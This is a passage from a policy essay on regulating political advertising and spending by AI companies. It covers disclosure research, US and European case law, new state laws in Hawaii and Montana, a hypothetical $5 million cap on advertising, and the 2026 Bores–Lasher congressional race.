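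People also have to notice the label. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people a news page containing an article paid for by an advertiser, and only 17 recognised it as advertising. In a second experiment, which tracked eye movements, about 40% looked at a label at the top of the article, 60% at one at the bottom and 90% at one in the middle. If a reassuring article about AI carried a label naming the company behind it, and everyone who noticed the label raised their estimate of high risk from 4% to 21%, as they should in the earlier example, the average estimate would be about 11% with the label at the top and 19% with it in the middle. A law that requires a label without saying where it should go could therefore lose about half its effect.

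A label can also make the speaker less honest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had about 150 students play either estimators, who guessed the value of a jar of coins from a distance, or advisers, who could examine the jar closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average, while those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20. The latter figure rose to about $24 when estimators were told about the conflict of interest. The estimators discounted this advice, but not enough. They guessed about $18, compared with $17 when they weren't told, and so ended up further from the true value.

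Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, and some may have felt that a warning freed them to push harder. An AI company whose name must appear on every message might react the same way. But the advisers in this study had no reputation to protect and couldn't refuse the incentive. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid one. A company that would have to put its name on an influencer's video might decide not to buy it. OpenAI's insistence that it had no tie to Build American AI suggests that companies care about such associations.

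The insurance example doesn't apply neatly to AI, because people who think Anthropic exaggerates risk will react differently to a label with its name than people who think it downplays risk. No published experiment seems to have tested payer labels on messages about frontier risk. Researchers could easily run one by attributing the same statement about a model's safety to the developer, a group the developer funds, or an independent laboratory.

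Officials need payer disclosure too, because they can mistake a company's view for independent support. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Non-profits became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after its foundation gave them money. Their comments were also worded more like the company's than other non-profits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final version more closely resembled the company's comments.

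The study can't rule out innocent explanations, since companies tend to fund groups that already agree with them. Either way, a regulator would be wrong to count three letters as three independent opinions. The Supreme Court deals with a similar problem by requiring outside groups that submit briefs to say whether anyone else paid for the briefs. Agencies that write AI rules could ask commenters the same question at almost no cost.

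### The case for keeping donors private

The strongest argument for donor privacy comes from the civil rights movement. In the 1950s Alabama tried to force the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) to hand over its list of members in the state. The NAACP refused, and a state court fined it $100,000. The association showed that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, and in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that forcing it to disclose the list would violate its members' right to associate freely.

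The Court has also protected anonymous speech. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a local school tax. In 1995 the Court struck down the law she was fined under, reasoning that authors may have good reasons to stay anonymous and that readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it.

The earlier example of the listener shows the limit of that reasoning. Readers can assess an argument about taxes for themselves, but the value of a statement based on private evidence, such as "our tests found little danger", depends almost entirely on who makes it. Disclosing who paid for a message is therefore more important for factual claims about AI models than for arguments about policy.

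*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) made broad disclosure laws harder to defend. California required charities to report their largest donors to the state confidentially, to help it investigate fraud. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3 for every charity, including those whose donors had nothing to fear from disclosure. The Court held that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to its purpose, though it need not be the least restrictive option. California collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but had hardly ever used them to start an investigation. The state had also accidentally put almost 2,000 of the confidential forms online. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the ruling put a "bull's-eye" on disclosure requirements.

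Disclosure rules are more legally secure for election advertising. In *Citizens United* the Court also upheld, by eight votes to one, the rules requiring groups to put their names on advertisements and report who funded them. It rejected Citizens United's argument that the rules could cover only advertisements that in effect tell people how to vote, because voters have an interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate shortly before an election. Justice Thomas dissented on this point, citing the harassment of donors to a 2008 campaign against same-sex marriage in California.

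Since *Bonta*, federal appeals courts have let Rhode Island require some groups to list their five largest donors on election advertisements, and have let San Francisco require some committees to name their donors' donors. In 2022, Arizona's voters approved a law that requires disclosure of the original source of large sums. These rules would reveal the people behind Public First Action's super PACs, but only where they apply.

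It is less clear whether a state could require the same disclosure for an advertisement against an AI bill that names no candidate. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a duty to report who pays for direct lobbying, reasoning that legislators need to know who is behind the pressure on them. Some lower courts have upheld state laws on grassroots lobbying for similar reasons. In 2009, a federal appeals court rejected the National Association of Manufacturers' challenge to a rule requiring lobbying groups to name backers who help direct their work. A law limited to large payments for advertising about pending legislation would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, but one requiring every group that talks about AI to list all its donors would probably fail.

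A high threshold also answers most of the privacy objection. An engineer at an AI company who gives $200 to a group campaigning against her employer has a good reason to want privacy, and the public gains almost nothing from learning her name. A donor who gives $5 million affects what millions of people hear. Courts can still exempt a group that shows its donors face a reasonable probability of harassment, as the Supreme Court did for the Socialist Workers Party in 1982.

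### The bills of 2026 and Europe's experience

In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers (PAID) Act, which would require some influencer posts to state whether a political committee paid for them. Representative Mark Takano had introduced a version in the House, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has a separate bill that would make influencers disclose paid political speech. Schiff's bill follows the law in California, where disclosures showed that some influencers had received hundreds of thousands of dollars for supporting Tom Steyer, a billionaire candidate for governor. Texas has a rule for influencers paid more than $100 to post for a candidate, and some moderate Republicans supported the rule, according to Tani.

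The PAID Act would close the gap between disclosure rules for paid product endorsements and those for paid posts about politicians. It would leave open the gap that matters most for AI, because it covers only posts that political committees pay for. Build American AI is a social welfare organisation, and the clients behind Urban Legend's campaigns could be companies. The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising covers far more.

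| | PAID Act (proposed) | California | EU Regulation 2024/900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payments it covers | Political committees | Campaign committees | Any sponsor |
| Advertising about a law, with no candidate or ballot measure | No | No | Yes |
| What the audience learns | That a committee paid | Which committee paid | Sponsor, who controls it, amount spent and law or vote concerned |

The European rules have applied in full since October 2025. They treat a paid message as political if it is designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law, and is likely to do so. A paid video against the EU's AI Act would need a label even if it named no politician. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target such advertising, and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their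 annual worldwide turnover.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertising in the EU, saying that the definition was too broad to apply reliably. Meta made the same decision in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable, and also stopped selling advertisements about social issues. Both companies had a commercial reason to stop, because political advertising in Europe earned them little compared with the possible fines.

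Labelling rules can't inform anyone about advertisements that no longer run. Europeans also lost some of the transparency they already had. Google and Meta had kept searchable archives of political advertisements, showing the buyer's name and a range for the cost. In September 2025 the Irish writer Liz Carolan reported that seven years of European political advertisements had disappeared from Google's archive. Newspapers, broadcasters and billboard companies still sell political advertising and have to label it, but researchers can't search all of it in one place.

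The withdrawal made it harder to buy influence over European AI law through the two largest sellers of online advertising. But it applied to every buyer, and some have no other way to reach people. A small group that wants to warn about frontier risk can't pay to reach strangers on Instagram. An AI company still has its lobbyists, its executives' interviews and its product ads, which can call a model safe as long as they avoid politics. Google and Meta also own chatbots that can answer Europeans' questions about AI regulation. No published study seems to have measured whether Europeans became better or worse informed, but the withdrawal probably hurt developers less than it hurt their critics.

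Fake accounts and undeclared payments to influencers may also have become more attractive. The regulation covers paid posts, but a regulator has to find them first. The Midas Project needed more than a year's worth of links to find one firm's campaigns.

American lawmakers have less reason to fear that Google and Meta would leave the political advertising market. The Campaign Legal Center cites a projection of more than $10 billion in political advertising for the 2026 midterms, so leaving would mean giving up a lot of revenue. Congress could lower the risk further by making payers and paid creators responsible for accurate labels, and fining platforms only if they remove a label or ignore a regulator's notice. Sponsors willing to lie could evade this rule more easily than the European system, which requires sellers to check the information they receive. But the rule would cover Build American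 AI's videos, and platforms could keep selling advertisements to both sides.

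## Spending limits and whether they are lawful

Spending limits are much harder to defend in an American court than payer disclosure rules, because limits restrict how much a company can spend. But the United States already limits some kinds of political spending, and whether a court would uphold a limit depends heavily on its form.

### Limits that already exist

US charities that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not campaign for or against candidates, but they may lobby up to a limit. Under a formula that a charity can opt into, it may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. A charity reaches that maximum with a budget of $17 million, and one with a budget of $100 million may spend only 1% of it on lobbying.

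A charity can spend no more than a quarter of its lobbying allowance on grassroots lobbying, so one that wants the public to press Congress for an AI safety law can spend at most $250,000 a year on such appeals. It owes a 25% tax on anything above the limits and can lose its tax exemption if it keeps exceeding them.

In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld limits on charities' lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income. The Court treated this deduction as a subsidy and reasoned that Congress doesn't have to subsidise lobbying. A charity can still lobby through a sister social welfare organisation, whose donors get no deduction.

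Businesses face a milder rule. They can normally deduct advertising costs from their taxable profits, but section 162(e) of the tax code removes that deduction for lobbying, election spending and appeals to the public about elections, legislation or referendums. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a profitable company saves $2.1 million in tax if it spends $10 million advertising a chatbot, but nothing if it spends the same amount opposing an AI bill. The rule has little immediate effect on a loss-making company, because it owes no tax. Companies can generally still deduct advertising that discusses a subject such as AI broadly and doesn't mention legislation.

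Governments can also attach limits to contracts and licences. Federal contractors, for example, may not make political contributions. A federal appeals court upheld this ban for individual contractors in 2015 because officials who award contracts could demand contributions in return. In November 2026 Michigan's voters passed Proposal 2, which restricts donations by regulated utilities and by companies with more than $250,000 a year in government contracts, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Federal judge limits Michigan Proposal 2 enforcement amid legal battles* (2026). Proposal 2 could apply to an AI company with enough government business in Michigan.

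Two utilities have sued over Proposal 2, arguing that it violates the free speech rights of the companies, their executives and the executives' families. On 2 December, the day before the measure took effect, a federal judge barred the state for 28 days from treating the Mackinac Center, a think tank, as a political committee. The judge found that the measure's disclosure rules seemed to cover "anyone engaged in issue discussion at any time", according to CBS News' *Federal judge grants temporary restraining order to Mackinac Center against Proposal 2*. His order did not affect the limits on utilities and contractors.

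The United States has no general cap on issue advertising, but Canada caps it during election campaigns. The Canadian cap covers advertisements that take a position on an issue associated with a party or candidate, and it limits each outside group to several hundred thousand Canadian dollars. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the law in 2004, rejecting a challenge by Stephen Harper, who later became prime minister.

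A company can also agree to a limit. In November 1998 the four largest US tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states that had sued or could have sued over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop using billboards and cartoon characters, and to close the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group. They also promised not to oppose certain state laws, such as limits on children's access to cigarette vending machines.

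States probably couldn't have imposed all of the tobacco settlement's restrictions by law. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts' rules on outdoor advertising for cigars and smokeless tobacco near schools, although the state was trying to protect children. The settlement's billboard restrictions were broader, but they stood because the companies had consented to them. The settlement never capped the companies' total advertising.

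### How the Supreme Court came to protect corporate advocacy

Massachusetts used to bar companies from spending money to influence a referendum unless the question materially affected their business, and the law specified that a question about taxing individuals never did. Executives who broke the law risked a year in prison. In 1976 two banks and three other companies wanted to campaign against a proposed graduated income tax.

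In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell argued that the main question was whether the First Amendment protects this kind of speech, not whether companies have the same rights as people. The amendment plainly protects debate about a tax, and he reasoned that such speech was just as useful to voters when it came from a company.

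Massachusetts had argued that corporate money would drown out citizens and damage their confidence in government. Powell replied that the state had no evidence that this had happened, and that the power to persuade voters is no reason to silence a speaker. He said the answer might change if a state could show that corporate advocacy was about to undermine democracy. Massachusetts also wanted to protect shareholders who disagreed with a company's views. But the law would have barred a company from spending even if all its shareholders agreed, and it let companies lobby legislators on the same question.

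*Consolidated Edison v. Public Service Commission* (1980) is the closest case to a dispute about AI. In 1976 the New York utility put a leaflet in its customers' bills arguing that the country needed nuclear power. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked to include a rebuttal in the next bill, and the company refused. The state utility commission declined to make the company include the rebuttal and instead banned utilities from using bill inserts to discuss controversial public questions, including nuclear power.

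The company won by seven votes to two. Utilities could still enclose material on uncontroversial subjects, so the ban depended on what the leaflets said, and New York had to show a compelling reason for it. The state argued that customers were a captive audience, but the Court answered that they could throw the leaflet away. The state also argued that customers might be paying for the company's politics, but the Court saw no sign that the commission couldn't exclude the cost of the leaflets when it set electricity prices.

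Consolidated Edison was a regulated monopoly arguing for a dangerous technology it profited from. New York had more control over the company than any government has over OpenAI, but still couldn't stop it from making that argument. In 1986 the Court also ruled that California couldn't force another utility to include a critic's newsletter in its billing envelopes, which would make it hard to require an AI company to carry its opponents' replies.

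*Citizens United* extended this reasoning from referendums to elections. Citizens United, a conservative non-profit, wanted to promote a film attacking Hillary Clinton during her 2008 presidential campaign. Federal law barred corporations and unions from spending their own funds on such advertising, but let them set up an ordinary PAC funded by voluntary donations. Five of the nine justices held that a PAC was no substitute, because it is a separate organisation, so the corporation itself isn't speaking, and its rules are burdensome.

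The majority rejected three arguments for the ban:

- **Distortion.** In 1990 the Court had let Michigan limit corporate election spending because companies can use wealth gained in the marketplace to distort politics. The majority overruled that decision, arguing that the same logic would let the government silence newspaper companies.
- **Corruption.** The majority held that spending without a candidate's involvement doesn't give rise to corruption.
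- **Shareholders.** Shareholders who object can use their votes in the company.

The four dissenters replied that companies can't vote or hold office, and that their interests may conflict with those of citizens. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a liberal group on most questions, had supported Citizens United's challenge to the advertising rules. It argued that the rules also restricted non-profits like itself that criticise officeholders shortly before elections. The ACLU usually proposes public funding for campaigns and reasonable disclosure rules instead.

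The Court has since continued in the same direction. Until June 2026, limits on what a party committee could spend in coordination with a candidate ranged by state from $65,300 to $130,600 for House candidates and reached $4 million for Senate candidates, CBS News reported. The limits were meant to stop donors who had given a candidate the legal maximum from giving more through the party, which could spend the money as the candidate wished.

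The Court accepted that argument in 2001, but overruled that decision by six votes to three in *NRSC v. FEC*. The majority found the limits on parties' coordinated spending disproportionate and not narrowly tailored to preventing circumvention, according to an article republished by Mondaq (2026). Limits on gifts to parties, and on coordination between candidates and super PACs, remain. Spending that a party coordinates with its candidate is close to giving the candidate money, so a Court that rejects a cap on it is unlikely to accept one on advertising that doesn't mention a candidate.

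### States that withhold the power to spend

Some states are trying to get around these rulings. Tom Moore, a former FEC lawyer at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, bases his argument on the old principle that a corporation has only the powers its state gives it. States once granted powers narrowly, such as the power to run a toll bridge, but about a century ago they began letting corporations do almost anything a person could do. Moore argues that *Citizens United* protected corporations that already had the power to spend on politics, and that no court has said a state must grant that power. Without it, "the right to do so has no meaning", according to the Center's paper (quoted in KTVU, *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics*, 2026).

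Hawaii became the first state to adopt the idea when Governor Josh Green signed SB 2471, now Act 11, on 14 May 2026. In November, Montana voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, by about 65% to 34%. Details of the two laws come from the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) and the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*.

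| | Hawaii's Act 11 | Montana's Initiative 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not spend | Companies, non-profits, partnerships and associations, including those from other states | Much the same |
| On what | Candidates, parties, political committees and ballot measures | The same |
| Who or what is exempt | Individuals, news and commentary | Individuals, political committees, news and commentary |
| Penalties | Include suspension, loss of state contracts or tax exemption, and dissolution | Loss of limited liability and other privileges under Montana law, at least until the company gives up the money it spent |
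| In force | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027, unless a court blocks it |
| Who is suing | Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Montana's Republican Party and four non-profits |

Political committees in Hawaii can keep operating under existing rules but can't spend money from corporations, according to Maui Now's *Governor signs bill into law limiting corporate political spending in Hawaiʻi* (2026). Montana bars companies from giving to political committees.

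Neither law's definition of banned spending covers lobbying or advertising about a bill. Moore's plan would also let companies lobby, the Associated Press reported. Build American AI could therefore keep advertising against AI regulation in both states, and individual donors such as the Brockmans could still fund super PACs. In state races, the laws would stop companies such as Meta from funding super PACs and would stop Public First Action from passing its donors' money to them.

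No court had blocked either law by late November. Both Hawaii suits are before federal judge Leslie Kobayashi. On 13 October she held a hearing on the think tank's request for an injunction. She then cancelled a November hearing on the Chamber's request because she could decide it from the written arguments. She had ruled on neither request by 13 November, according to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), a page run by a group that supports the law.

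The plaintiffs challenging Montana's I-194 sued 18 minutes before news organisations called the result of the vote (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). The state's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, will enforce the law until a court tells him to stop, but won't defend its constitutionality (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won't defend I-194's constitutionality*). He told the court that the measure "plainly violates the First Amendment" under *Bellotti* and *Citizens United* (Nossaman, 2026, *Compliance Notes*). The group behind the initiative has asked to defend it instead (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*).

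Hawaii may have a similar problem. The attorney general's office opposed the bill before it passed, warning that it would be hard and expensive to defend, although the office has since opposed the Chamber's request for an injunction. The governor is replacing the attorney general, and in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urges state senators to ask the nominee where he stands on the law.

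### Whether the new theory can work

Bradley Smith, a Republican former FEC member who chairs the Institute for Free Speech, calls the state laws "gimmicks". His institute represents the think tank suing Hawaii. He told Salon that a state can't make people give up a constitutional right in return for an ordinary legal benefit. A state couldn't, for example, let people register their homes only if they promised not to borrow against them to pay for political activity. He also argues that states no longer write a special charter for each corporation, so the old idea that corporations have limited powers doesn't fit modern companies.

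The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that Hawaii would silence organisations because lawmakers dislike them. The law also covers groups formed outside the state, including the Chamber itself, according to the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026). Owen Yeates, a lawyer for the think tank, told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that people use organisations to exercise their own rights. A Hawaii resident could still spend alone on a ballot measure but couldn't pool money with neighbours through an ordinary non-profit.

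Moore is right that the Supreme Court has never ruled on a law that withdraws the power to spend. But the idea is much older than Hawaii's law. In his *Bellotti* dissent, which no other justice joined, Justice William Rehnquist argued that a state gives corporations limited liability and perpetual life for economic purposes and needn't let them use those advantages in politics. The majority in *Citizens United* later wrote that a state can't "exact as the price" of corporate privileges "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights". Moore could answer that a corporation has nothing to forfeit if it never had the power to spend.

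If a state can avoid the First Amendment by withholding a power from companies, it could create newspaper companies without the power to criticise the governor. This is the strongest reason to expect the Hawaii and Montana laws to fail. Both states exempt news, but nothing in the theory requires them to. To uphold the laws, a court would have to explain why a state may withhold the power to buy a political advertisement but not the power to print an editorial.

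Supporters also rely on the Montana Supreme Court's statement that the proposal "speaks only to powers, not rights". But the court was deciding whether the proposals could go before voters and how to describe them, not whether the First Amendment allows the ban. Courthouse News' *Montana Supreme Court certifies ballot measure on corporate election spending* reports that the court, ruling on a companion initiative, found that the attorney general's description could mislead voters into thinking the measure expressly revoked constitutional rights.

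Montana also had an earlier ban on corporate election spending, passed in 1912 after mining magnates known as the Copper Kings had dominated the state's politics for decades. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 2012 on the basis of *Citizens United*, as Thomas recounts in *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*. Montana had argued that its history of corruption justified the ban, but the Court ruled against the state without hearing oral argument.

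The theory is weakest for companies from other states. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so if a corporation has only the powers its home state grants, Delaware should decide whether they can spend on politics. Delaware earns much of its revenue from company registrations and has little reason to restrict the companies. Each new law therefore claims authority over any outside company that spends money on its state's elections. Hawaii's lawmakers also provided that the whole Act becomes invalid if a final judgment limits that claim in any way. So even a narrow final ruling that Hawaii can't apply the ban to the Chamber would end the ban for Hawaii's own companies too.

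Montana's main penalty is also weaker against out-of-state companies, because it removes only privileges granted under Montana law. A Delaware company would keep the limited liability that Delaware gives it. Montana could still ask a court to stop the spending or make the company give up the money.

### Limits in the United Kingdom

Britain limits outside groups' election spending. In the 12 months before a general election, a group that isn't a political party has to register if it spends more than £10,000 on campaigning. At the 2024 election, a registered group could spend about £760,000 across the country. Campaigners based abroad may spend only £700, though a British company can register. Spending counts if a reasonable person would think it was meant to influence how people vote, which can include promoting a policy closely associated with a party.

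Television and radio have a stricter rule that applies all year. The Communications Act 2003 bans broadcast advertising for political ends, which include changing the law and influencing public opinion on a controversial matter. A British version of Build American AI could put up posters about data centres or advertise online, but couldn't buy television slots for its policy campaign.

Animal Defenders International, a campaign group, challenged the ban. In 2005 it had planned a television advertisement showing a girl, then a chimpanzee, chained in an animal's cage. The body that cleared advertisements for broadcast refused to clear it because the group's aims were political. In *Animal Defenders International v. UK* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight.

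The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes. The majority accepted that Britain could try to stop rich groups from distorting public debate by buying access to a powerful medium. It gave weight to Parliament's careful examination of the ban and noted that the group could still use newspapers, the internet, leaflets and discussion programmes. It also accepted that a spending cap might not work as well as a ban, because a wealthy interest could set up many similar groups, each with a full allowance. The dissenters objected that the state was silencing groups in the name of democratic debate, and that it made little sense to single out broadcasting when people increasingly used the internet.

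British and American judges start from opposite premises. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the aim that the US Supreme Court had rejected in *Buckley*, and in *Citizens United* the Supreme Court refused to make an exception for corporations.

### A $5 million cap on AI policy advertising

If Congress barred each frontier developer from spending more than $5 million a year on advertising that takes a position on AI policy, a court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny. An advertisement against an AI bill probably isn't commercial speech, and the cap would apply only to certain speakers and one subject.

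The government would then need a compelling interest. Preventing corruption wouldn't qualify, because *Bellotti* found little risk of it where no candidate is involved. Protecting smaller speakers wouldn't qualify either, after *Buckley* and *Citizens United*. *Bellotti* did leave room for the government to prove that corporate advocacy threatens democracy itself. But two well-funded networks fought over AI in 2026, which makes it hard to argue that one side had silenced the other.

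The government's best argument for the cap would be that AI companies hold most of the evidence about a risk that could kill thousands of people, so their advertising can mislead voters about that risk. A court might accept this as a compelling interest, but it would probably still strike down the cap because the cap is not narrowly tailored. The cap would limit accurate advertisements as well as misleading ones, and a company could spend its whole $5 million on misleading ones. Congress could also address the problem while restricting less speech, by requiring companies to publish their evidence and disclose that they paid for the advertisements. An unsympathetic court would reject the interest itself and not reach the question of tailoring.

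The drafters would also have to decide whether the cap covers gifts such as Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action. If it didn't, a company could avoid the cap by paying another group to advertise. A cap that covered them would resemble Berkeley's limit on gifts to ballot-measure committees, which the Supreme Court struck down. In 2010 a federal appeals court also struck down limits on what individuals could give to groups that only spend independently of candidates, a decision that made super PACs possible.

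Congress could also refuse to buy from any AI company that exceeded the cap, but that would probably fail too. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive federal money for fighting AIDS, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded programme. Even if the Court upheld Hawaii's theory, it wouldn't help unless a state extended its definition of banned spending from elections to legislation.

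A settlement would be the safest route. OpenAI could agree to limit its policy advertising if a state dropped a lawsuit against it, and a court would probably enforce the promise because the company chose to make it. But the limit wouldn't bind Google or Meta. The settlement would also set a dangerous precedent, because an official who disliked a company's warnings about AI could demand silence in return for dropping a case.

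In Britain the $5 million cap would have no effect on television and radio, where the law already bans this advertising. Before a general election, the existing limit of about £760,000 would be stricter for any campaign meant to influence votes. The cap would therefore mostly affect newspaper, poster and online advertising that has no electoral purpose.

British judges would accept the aim that makes the cap unlawful in the United States, and would ask whether the restriction was proportionate. A cap interferes less with speech than the ban in *Animal Defenders*, and $5 million would still buy a lot of advertising. But the ban applied equally to everyone and covered only television and radio, while the cap would bind developers and leave their opponents free to spend. Parliament could improve its chances by applying the same limit to every large campaigner on AI policy. With that change the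 cap would probably survive, but this is quite uncertain because the ban in *Animal Defenders* was upheld by only nine votes to eight.

An American court that found the cap unlawful could block it immediately. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so a judge could only declare it incompatible with the Convention, and it would stay in force until Parliament or ministers changed it.

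## Whether spending limits would leave the public better informed

Supporters of spending limits usually argue that money buys attention, attention shapes what people believe, and one side of the AI debate has far more money than the other. They conclude that public belief drifts towards the richer side and that a cap would slow the drift. Whether or not a court would allow a cap, this argument depends on facts about advertising, and the 2026 elections provide plenty of them.

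### What the AI money said

Most of the election advertising that AI money bought in 2026 was not about AI. By June, both networks had largely avoided the subject, the Los Angeles Times reported. One advertisement quoted President Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman in Utah. Another applauded Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies. In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was a phrase about "promoting American technology investment", according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

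Koltai also found that the super PACs' online video advertisements often left AI out. Public First's groups changed their tone on Trump to suit the audience, just as Leading the Future's did. In Texas they backed both Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat, and neither advertisement mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least seven Texas candidates who had together received more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs by April.

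The industry had a good reason to avoid mentioning AI, which is unpopular. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the journalist Ryan Cooper's prediction that any message from Leading the Future "will almost certainly be dishonest", since groups with unpopular aims campaign on something else. "Dishonest" is too strong, because Gober may well be a Trump conservative, but viewers couldn't learn from the advertisement why people with AI money wanted him in Congress.

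Both networks probably avoided AI because they judged that voters cared more about other issues. Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue in Blue Rose Research's polling but still ranked only 29th out of 39. AI's unpopularity can't explain why Public First avoided the subject, since a group that wants stricter rules should gain from public distrust.

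Paid messages about AI itself came mostly from non-profits and influencers. Transformer reports that Build American AI's sign-up advertisements asked people to help the industry "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home. Innovation Council, the pro-Trump group that promised to spend $100 million, came closest to making a claim about frontier risk. Its web pages described concerns about AI safety, job losses and data centres' energy use as "hoaxes", according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. The pages later went offline.

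By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it ($21.3 million) on a single race in Manhattan. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

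Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει* reports that Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning group that opposes corporate influence in politics, thinks AI had become so unpopular that candidates no longer wanted Leading the Future's help. That may be true, but Leading the Future spent money on candidates in safe seats. Candidates who are certain to win don't need advertising, so this makes more sense as a way to earn a future legislator's goodwill than as an attempt to persuade voters. The spending is a reason to worry about corruption, but it has little to do with public information.

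### The race for New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a computer scientist who once worked for Palantir, sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a member of the state assembly. In 2026 he ran for Congress for a safely Democratic Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was vacating. He wanted mandatory independent safety tests for frontier models and contingency plans that might include a kill switch. His main rival, Micah Lasher, had endorsements from Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul and at least $10 million in backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

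When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, the prediction market Kalshi gave Lasher a 61% chance of winning and Bores 10%. Bores said he was sure the group wouldn't attack him over AI, "because they're in the wrong". But its first advertisement, in December, criticised him for wanting states to regulate AI. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that six weeks later, a new advertisement instead said Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars" from technology for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

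Think Big had spent almost $120,000 on the advertisement about AI regulation and soon spent $326,000 on the one about ICE. Bores's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the ICE advertisement false and defamatory, but the group didn't back down. Later advertisements mentioned that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022. One included the question, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

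The attacks on Bores drew in money to support him. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him. Over $13 million of this came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, whose largest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee. One advertisement from Public First's network said that Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written the RAISE Act in response.

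Bores's rivals made an issue of who was paying to support him. In a debate a few weeks before the vote, Lasher told viewers that Anthropic was spending a million dollars to elect Bores. Fortune (2026) reported that Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, called Bores's proposed regulation "a dream come true" for technology companies. Lasher's claim was at best imprecise, because Anthropic's terms barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections. Complete donor records would have shown voters whose money was being spent.

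On 23 June Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. He said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had shown an interest in the race. Bores called AI regulation "the fight of our time" as he conceded, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

It is hard to say what the spending achieved. Bores, the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed, lost, but Lasher had been the favourite from the start, and Bores seems to have gained ground during the campaign. He trailed by nine points in an April poll and by no more than four in any May poll. On the day before the vote, Kalshi prices implied a 31% chance that he would win.

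Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". During the campaign, his spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, told The Verge that she had expected to work hard to interest voters in AI regulation, and that his opponents had "started doing that work for us" in December. A losing campaign has an interest in calling the attack on it a blunder, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that industry money had made AI a more visible issue. Most of the money for Bores came near the end of the campaign, so it can't explain why voters noticed the subject earlier, though press coverage and his own campaigning might.

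Manhattan's voters probably learned that their state had an AI safety law and that people who had made fortunes in AI disagreed about the law's author. They learned almost nothing about how dangerous frontier models are, because the best-known advertisements on both sides offered no evidence about it.

### Whether the money changed what people believe

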